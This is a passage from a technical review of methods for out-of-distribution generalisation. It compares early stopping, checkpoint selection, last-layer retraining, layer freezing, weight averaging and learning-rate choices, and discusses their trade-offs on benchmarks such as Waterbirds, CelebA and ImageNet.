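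If the biased classifier had learned the core feature instead of the shortcut, the scores would be 50 for the core feature and 95 for the shortcut, and the signal would favor the shortcut. Just Train Twice has the same weakness, because it also depends on a first model that has learned the shortcut. For tasks with few classes, the paper recommends using the lowest of the K² accuracies instead of their average.

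### Early and final checkpoints under two optimisers

Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared early-stopped networks with the same kinds of networks at their last epoch. They were mainly studying the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights, while Adam adapts the step size for each weight. Before comparing the two, the researchers wanted to rule out the possibility that Adam looked worse under shift only because it trains faster and had overfitted by the end of a fixed-length run.

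Naganuma and colleagues tested early stopping on PACS and Office-Home, two collections of images in different styles, and on VLCS, which combines several photographic datasets. Early stopping kept OOD accuracy from falling under SGD but made little difference under Adam. They conclude that Adam's faster training doesn't explain its lower OOD accuracy. They show the differences as scatter plots and give no averages, so the benefit for SGD is hard to quantify.

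When SGD's OOD accuracy fell after the stopping point, its ID validation accuracy fell too. This looks like ordinary overfitting, so selecting a checkpoint by ID validation accuracy would have given a good stopping point without sacrificing ID accuracy. On the tumour slides, by contrast, the two accuracies moved in opposite directions.

Colored MNIST showed the reverse pattern. The colour matches the label in 80 or 90 percent of the training images, depending on the domain, but in only 10 percent of the test images. Under Adam, training past the early stopping point lowered ID accuracy and raised OOD accuracy. Naganuma and colleagues think Adam memorised individual training images, which kept it from relying on colour. The ten Adam networks with the best ID validation accuracy averaged 10.1 percent in the test domain. The ten with the best test accuracy averaged 52.4 percent, only slightly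 above the 50 percent expected from random guessing. On PACS, the same two ways of choosing gave averages of 82.4 and 82.6 percent.

### When an early checkpoint is worth its cost

Suppose a developer has two checkpoints and knows both accuracies of each. The early one has an ID cost c and gains g points on shifted data. If a share q of future data is shifted, the early checkpoint gains q × g points there and loses (1 − q) × c points on the rest. It has the higher overall accuracy when

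q > c / (c + g).

The next table applies this to the group DRO results of Sagawa and colleagues, treating worst-group accuracy as accuracy on shifted data. The last column uses a long run with a strong L2 penalty instead of the ordinary long run.

| Dataset | ID cost | Gain | Break-even share | Break-even share, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.2 | 9.1 | 32% | 71% |
| CelebA | 2.9 | 47.2 | 6% | 52% |
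| MultiNLI | 0.6 | 11.3 | 5% | penalty did not help |

On CelebA, the early checkpoint is a better choice than an ordinary long run once 6 percent of future photographs come from the shifted data. Compared with the long run with a strong penalty, it loses 1.7 points of ID accuracy and gains only 1.6 under the shift, so more than half the photographs would have to be shifted. A low break-even share, the share of shifted data at which both checkpoints do equally well, may just mean that the late checkpoint was bad. In the long card-game run, the early checkpoint lost 51 points of ID accuracy and gained 11.5 under the shift, so the break-even share is 82 percent.

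All these percentages are rough because the calculation uses worst-group accuracy, which means it treats every shifted example as a member of the worst group, such as a waterbird on land. A real shift would more likely bring a mixture. If half the shifted photographs in Waterbirds were from the worst group and the early checkpoint did no better or worse on the other half, the gain would shrink from 9.1 to 4.55 points and the break-even share would rise from 32 to 48 percent. If it lost 4.2 points on that other half, the share would be 63 percent. The worst group can also differ between checkpoints, in which case the difference between the two scores isn't a gain for any particular group. For a new hospital, whose slides belong to none of the old groups, the calculation needs accuracy measured on data from that hospital or one like it.

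The formula also counts all errors equally. If an error on shifted data does h times as much harm as an error on familiar data, the early checkpoint is better when

q > c / (c + h × g).

With h = 5, the share for Waterbirds drops from 32 to 8 percent.

Harm can also depend on the type of error. Suppose an early checkpoint of a tumour detector misses two fewer tumours per hundred patches than a later one but raises ten more false alarms. Its accuracy is 8 points lower, but if missing a tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it does less harm overall, because the two misses it avoids would do as much harm as 20 false alarms. A developer in that position should use average harm instead of accuracy in the calculation.

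Worst-group accuracy measures how many members of a group the model gets right, but not how often a given prediction is wrong. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is its lowest value across classes. A checkpoint chosen to miss fewer sick patients may therefore flag more healthy ones for further tests.

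### The best of many checkpoints

The gain g is easy to overestimate. If a practitioner scores 20 checkpoints on 100 labelled examples each, and all 20 are exactly 80 percent accurate on the target data, each score has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would be about 7.5 points too high on average. With 1,000 examples, it would still be 2.4 points too high.

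Checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes, which shrinks the apparent gain from picking the best one. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the best of the 20 will appear to beat the final checkpoint by about 3.7 points on 100 examples, half as much as before, although the true gain is still zero. If the early checkpoint loses 3 points of ID accuracy, then by the break-even formula it would seem better whenever more than 45 percent of future data are shifted, although it is never better.

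The simplest protection is to split the target sample, choose the checkpoint on one half and measure its gain on the other. This gives an estimate that the selection hasn't inflated, but the choice is noisier because it uses fewer examples. Comparing only a few checkpoints, picked in advance, also helps. DomainBed takes this to the extreme by banning early stopping under the oracle rule, which leaves one checkpoint per run.

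Splitting the sample does not help when the whole sample is unusual. In *What Does LOL Measure?*, selection inflated the score more on a test set of 100 images than on one of 15, the opposite of what sampling noise would produce. Splitting the larger set would have left dark reference photographs in both halves.

Choosing a checkpoint sometimes gains little over using the final one. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this on language models and found that, over 75 training runs, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the final one. Choosing by the accuracy of the model's own answers works slightly better with more validation data. On mathematics problems, going from 32 validation examples to about 310 improved test accuracy by 0.32 points. In another comparison, going from 32 to 1,024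 questions added 0.87 points, but it was still unclear whether the chosen checkpoints were any better than the final one.

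## Keeping early features while training to completion

An early checkpoint can have lower ID accuracy because it makes mistakes that more training would fix and because it relies less on shortcuts that help on ID data. A method that keeps the early features while training to completion can fix those mistakes, but it can't recover the accuracy that the shortcuts would add. In example A of the two-feature model, any classifier that follows the core feature scores 85 percent in distribution however long it trains, because gaining the other 10 points requires the shortcut.

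The right method also depends on what late training damages. If the network still computes the core feature but gives it too little weight, training a new last layer is enough. If the features themselves get worse, the method has to protect the earlier layers during training.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues train the whole network to completion with ERM, then replace its last layer with a new one trained on a smaller, group-balanced dataset. With a pretrained network, they reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 60 to 81 percent for ordinary ERM in various papers. A new last layer can only recombine features that the network already computes, so late training can't have erased the core feature. Early stopping adds little if balanced data are available, since Izmailov and colleagues found early and late checkpoints about equally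 good after retraining the last layer.

The exception is a network that never learned the core feature well, as happened when Kirichenko and colleagues trained from scratch on pictures whose digit always matched the label. The balanced data are also essential. When Teney and colleagues retrained only the last layer on ordinary ID data from the tumour slides, OOD accuracy fell as training continued.

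Like early stopping, retraining loses the shortcut information. In example A, balancing the groups makes the shortcut independent of the label, so regression gives it a weight of zero and the core feature a contribution of 0.7. The classifier then scores 85 percent with or without the shift, the same as the early checkpoint. Retraining has the advantage of not requiring a search for the right epoch, but it does require group labels. Balancing also can't be applied to a new hospital whose slides belong to none of the old groups.

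### Freezing the layers nearest the input

A new last layer is less useful when the earlier layers handle blurred or noisy images poorly. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares a ResNet-18's features for clean images with its features for corrupted versions of the same images at many points during training. In the *shallow* layers, which are nearest the input and respond to edges and textures, the two sets of features were most alike early in training and grew less alike as training went on. Yang and colleagues call this decline *robustness fading*. They did not see it in deeper layers, and they propose two ways to prevent it.

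*Early-Phase Stabilization* freezes the shallow layers:

1. Train all layers normally until a chosen early epoch.
2. Stop updating the shallow layers.
3. Train the deeper layers to the end.

*Asymmetric Weight Reversion* lets the shallow layers keep training for a while and then turns them back:

1. Train all layers normally, and save a copy of the shallow layers' weights at an early epoch.
2. At a later epoch, put the saved copy back into the network, leaving the deeper layers as they are.
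3. Train to the end with a much lower learning rate for the shallow layers, so that the deeper layers adapt to them.

The main test used a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on ImageNet for 90 epochs. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to the test images, rose from 39.2 percent to 42.5 percent with stabilization and 43.1 percent with reversion. Yang and colleagues don't list the clean accuracy of these three networks. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, both methods lowered the clean accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small network, from 84.6 to 84.2 percent. Four other architectures showed changes ranging from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 0.9.

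Clean accuracy fell more on the full ImageNet. Yang and colleagues added each method to five training recipes that already included data augmentation or regularisation, and clean accuracy fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points in nine of the ten combinations. Corruption error averaged over four test sets fell in all ten combinations, but error on one of those sets rose in six. The methods therefore trade some ID accuracy for robustness, as an early checkpoint does. The paper doesn't compare them with stopping the whole network early, so it is unknown whether they offer a better trade.

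It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from anything the network learns early. When Yang and colleagues froze the shallow layers of a ResNet-18 at different epochs from 0 to 40, robustness declined slightly with later freezing. Freezing at epoch 0 leaves those layers with their random initial weights, so part of the gain may come simply from keeping them from fitting the fine detail of clean images.

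A network that is robust to corruption may still rely on shortcuts. It could recognise lakes through fog, for example, and still call every bird on a lake a waterbird. Yang and colleagues limit their claim to corruptions and note that other shifts can involve changes in meaning or context.

### Unfreezing from the top down

*Gradual unfreezing* freezes the shallow layers at the start of training instead of at the end. It first trains only the last layer, then unfreezes the next block of layers towards the input every k steps until the whole network is training. Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, suspect that with a pretrained network this limits feature distortion much as linear probing followed by fine-tuning does.

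On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, there was a short range of k in which accuracy on corrupted images improved while ID accuracy barely changed, after which ID accuracy dropped sharply. To find that range without OOD data, Liu and Gurevych tracked how sensitive the network's predictions were to small changes in its weights, and set k to the step at which this sensitivity levelled off. The table shows ID performance, then OOD performance, with k chosen this way.

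| Training data → OOD data | Standard training | Gradual unfreezing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → corrupted images | 93.3 / 72.4 | 93.0 / 73.6 |
| CIFAR-100 → corrupted images | 71.1 / 45.1 | 70.8 / 45.8 |
| English questions about a text → other languages (F1 score) | 83.0 / 68.7 | 83.8 / 70.7 |
| English sentence pairs → other languages | 83.2 / 71.8 | 83.4 / 72.5 |

These gains are small, but ID accuracy barely falls. The only test with a known shortcut was Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy rose from 56.93 to 58.29 percent and average accuracy stayed at 96.88 percent. Liu and Gurevych take this as confirmation that gradual unfreezing discourages spurious features. The evidence for that is weak, because the gain is 1.4 points over four runs and they don't report how much the runs varied. Retraining the last layer gives a much larger gain on the same dataset. Liu and Gurevych did not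 compare gradual unfreezing with an early checkpoint.

### Averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Another approach is to let fine-tuning finish and then move part of the way back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call their version WiSE-FT. It starts from a model such as CLIP that can already classify images without fine-tuning. If θ₀ stands for its weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ for its weights afterwards, the new weights are

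θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either original.

The table gives accuracy in percent for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. The shifted data are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and a set of sketches.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
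| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of the two, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Only the last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Average with CLIP, α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 75.9 |

When the whole network was fine-tuned, averaging beat both original models on ImageNet and under distribution shift. It raised accuracy under shift by 8.3 points and ImageNet accuracy by 0.6. When only the last layer was fine-tuned, the same α lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points. On six more shifts, including satellite images, wildlife photographs and video frames, α = 0.5 raised accuracy under shift by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered ID accuracy by at most 0.3.

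Wortsman and colleagues compared their method with early stopping by evaluating a smaller CLIP model at various points during fine-tuning. They also varied the learning rate, the number of epochs and a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights. None of these approaches matched the best combinations of ID and OOD accuracy that averaging reached.

The one-weight formula for fine-tuning suggests a reason. When a direction with st = 5 has moved 99 percent of the way from its pretrained value to its final one, a direction with st = 0.05 has moved only 5 percent. Averaging the pretrained and fully fine-tuned weights with α = 0.5 moves both directions 50 percent of the way. If a shortcut lies in a high-variance direction, early stopping hardly reduces the change in that direction, while averaging halves it. Averaging also keeps half of what fine-tuning learned slowly, most of which an early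 checkpoint would lack.

Still, halving the change does not guarantee that the model stops following the shortcut. In example A, averaging the checkpoint at t = 0.36 with the final weights gives a classifier that follows the core feature as long as the final weights make up less than about 43 percent of the mixture. It then scores 85 percent with or without the shift. Above that threshold, it follows the shortcut and scores 95 percent without the shift and 50 percent with it. No mixture scores 95 percent without the shift and 85 percent with it, because the model has only these two features.

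Wortsman and colleagues found that CLIP and its fine-tuned version often make different mistakes, and that CLIP is more confident on shifted images while the fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet. When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the two models' weights is the same as averaging their outputs, so the more confident model tends to determine the combined prediction. Most of these shifts involve new kinds of images, though, and none isolates a known shortcut as Waterbirds does.

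Averaging also needs a useful starting model. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports that before fine-tuning, CLIP scored 50.5 percent in distribution and 51.6 percent out of distribution on the tumour slides of Camelyon17. That is about chance for two classes, so there was little robustness to preserve. Averaging still helped on the satellite and wildlife images, which have many classes, even though CLIP began below 30 percent on them.

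The two sets of weights must also be compatible. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a network that performs at chance. Networks that share a starting point tend to stay connected by a path of low error, but a different kind of fine-tuning may break the connection. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) found that an intermediate α was no longer close to the best with its own fine-tuning method, and suggests that the weights may have moved too far from the pretrained ones.

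### Averaging along the training run

One can also average many checkpoints from a single run. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, do this with a rule that uses only ID validation loss:

1. Start averaging at the first point where the validation loss fails to improve over the next few checks.
2. Add the weights from every training step to the average.
3. Stop when the validation loss has stayed 20 or 30 percent above its value at the starting point for several checks in a row.

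If the start is step a and the end is step b, the final weights are

θ = (θ_a + θ_(a+1) + … + θ_b) / (b − a + 1).

Cha and colleagues argue that ordinary training ends near the edge of a broad region of low loss, where a small change in the data can cause a large increase in error, and that the weight average lies closer to the middle. On PACS, averaging raised ID accuracy from 96.6 to 97.7 percent and OOD accuracy from 85.3 to 87.1 percent. They had already selected the ERM baseline on ID validation data, so these gains are in addition to any from ordinary model selection. They did not compare the average with a checkpoint chosen for its OOD accuracy.

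Average OOD accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 63.3 percent in earlier ERM results to 66.9 percent with averaging. Part of that gain came from training three times as long on DomainNet, which by itself raised ERM accuracy there from 40.9 to 44.0 percent. Compared with Cha and colleagues' own ERM runs, which averaged 64.2 percent, the gain is 2.7 points instead of 3.6.

SWAD's results still depend partly on when averaging stops. Extending the average to the end of training lowered OOD accuracy on VLCS from 78.9 to 77.6 percent, but didn't change it on PACS. Averaging also helped little on a test that puts ImageNet objects in front of misleading backgrounds, where accuracy rose from 8.7 percent with ERM to 11.8 percent with SWAD.

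### Penalising selected changes to a language model

In the card-game experiments, restoring the singular vectors of a language model's weight matrices brought back some OOD accuracy. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) turns this into a penalty that applies throughout fine-tuning. For each pretrained matrix W₀, the method first finds the k left and k right singular vectors with the largest singular values, and stores them as the columns of U and V. It then minimises

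loss = fine-tuning loss + λ Σ ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²,

summed over the matrices, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero at the start and grows only if fine-tuning changes how W acts between the leading directions. All other directions can change freely. With k at its maximum, the formula becomes an ordinary penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, which is roughly what early stopping imposes. Very large values of k held back learning of the new task, and the main experiments used k = 768.

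These experiments fine-tuned three models on worked mathematics solutions. In the table, the first number is the average score on six mathematics benchmarks (ID), and the second is the average on six others (OOD), which cover science, general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 / 41.6 | 25.7 / 43.3 | 26.0 / 43.4 |
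| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 / 54.1 | 37.8 / 52.7 | 39.2 / 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.7 / 47.3 | 25.7 / 41.1 | 26.9 / 42.8 |

The penalty improved both scores for every model and took 6 percent more computing time, though Llama gained only 0.1 point OOD. The smallest Qwen model scored 1.6 points higher OOD than it did with standard fine-tuning, but this recovered only about a quarter of the points lost to standard fine-tuning. Compared with the original model, the version fine-tuned with the penalty scored 0.2 points higher in mathematics and 4.6 points lower elsewhere, so most developers would do better not to fine-tune this model on these data at all. After a later stage of reinforcement learning, the penalised models were still 1.1 to 1.4 points ahead on the OOD benchmarks.

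The main experiments compare the penalty only with other complete runs. An early checkpoint of standard fine-tuning would have been a natural comparison, since it also stays close to the pretrained weights. The OOD benchmarks mostly measure whether the model has forgotten other skills, so they provide little evidence about shortcuts in the mathematics data.

### Larger steps instead of fewer

Shortcut use can also depend on the learning rate. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained most of their networks without early stopping, until they classified every training example correctly. Like importance tempering, a large learning rate is meant to work in a network that fits all its training data, but it needs no group labels.

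In one version of Colored MNIST, the colour was misleading in 2.5 percent of the training images and carried no information in the test images. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 ranged from 68.3 to 91.5 percent depending on the learning rate, and higher rates generally gave better accuracy. On a dataset that pairs objects with digits, it ranged from 26.2 to 47.5 percent. The accuracy of a simple fully connected network on the same kind of data stayed between 35.2 and 35.4 percent across learning rates.

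Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly while it still relies on the shortcut. It then gets the counterexamples confidently wrong, and they dominate the gradient. The logistic loss shows the size of this effect. With two classes and 2.5 percent counterexamples, suppose the network follows the shortcut and its output favours the shortcut's answer by a margin m. The counterexamples' pull on the output, relative to that of all other examples, is

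(0.025 / 0.975) × e^m.

At m = 3.7 the two pulls are about equal, and a network with only the shortcut would settle there. If a large step takes it to m = 6, the counterexamples pull ten times as hard as everything else combined. With small steps, the network seldom overshoots and can memorise the counterexamples one by one. In the experiments, the counterexamples' peak share of the training loss correlated strongly with accuracy on the test without the shortcut, which fits this account but doesn't prove it.

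The gains are less impressive on photographs. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained vision transformer ranged from 40.9 to 48.2 percent. The best of these is about what tuned ERM reaches in other papers and far below group DRO's 88.9 percent. The lower scores may therefore reflect learning rates that were too small. Barsbey and colleagues also don't report ID accuracy separately for the shortcut datasets, so any loss there is unknown.

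In fine-tuning, a larger learning rate can have the opposite effect. When Wortsman and colleagues raised it from a small to a moderate value, CLIP gained 5 points on ImageNet and lost 8 under shift. Larger steps can amplify the counterexamples in Colored MNIST, but ImageNet has no distinct set of examples that would correct the loss of CLIP's broader skills. Larger steps there may therefore mainly move the model further from weights that already worked.
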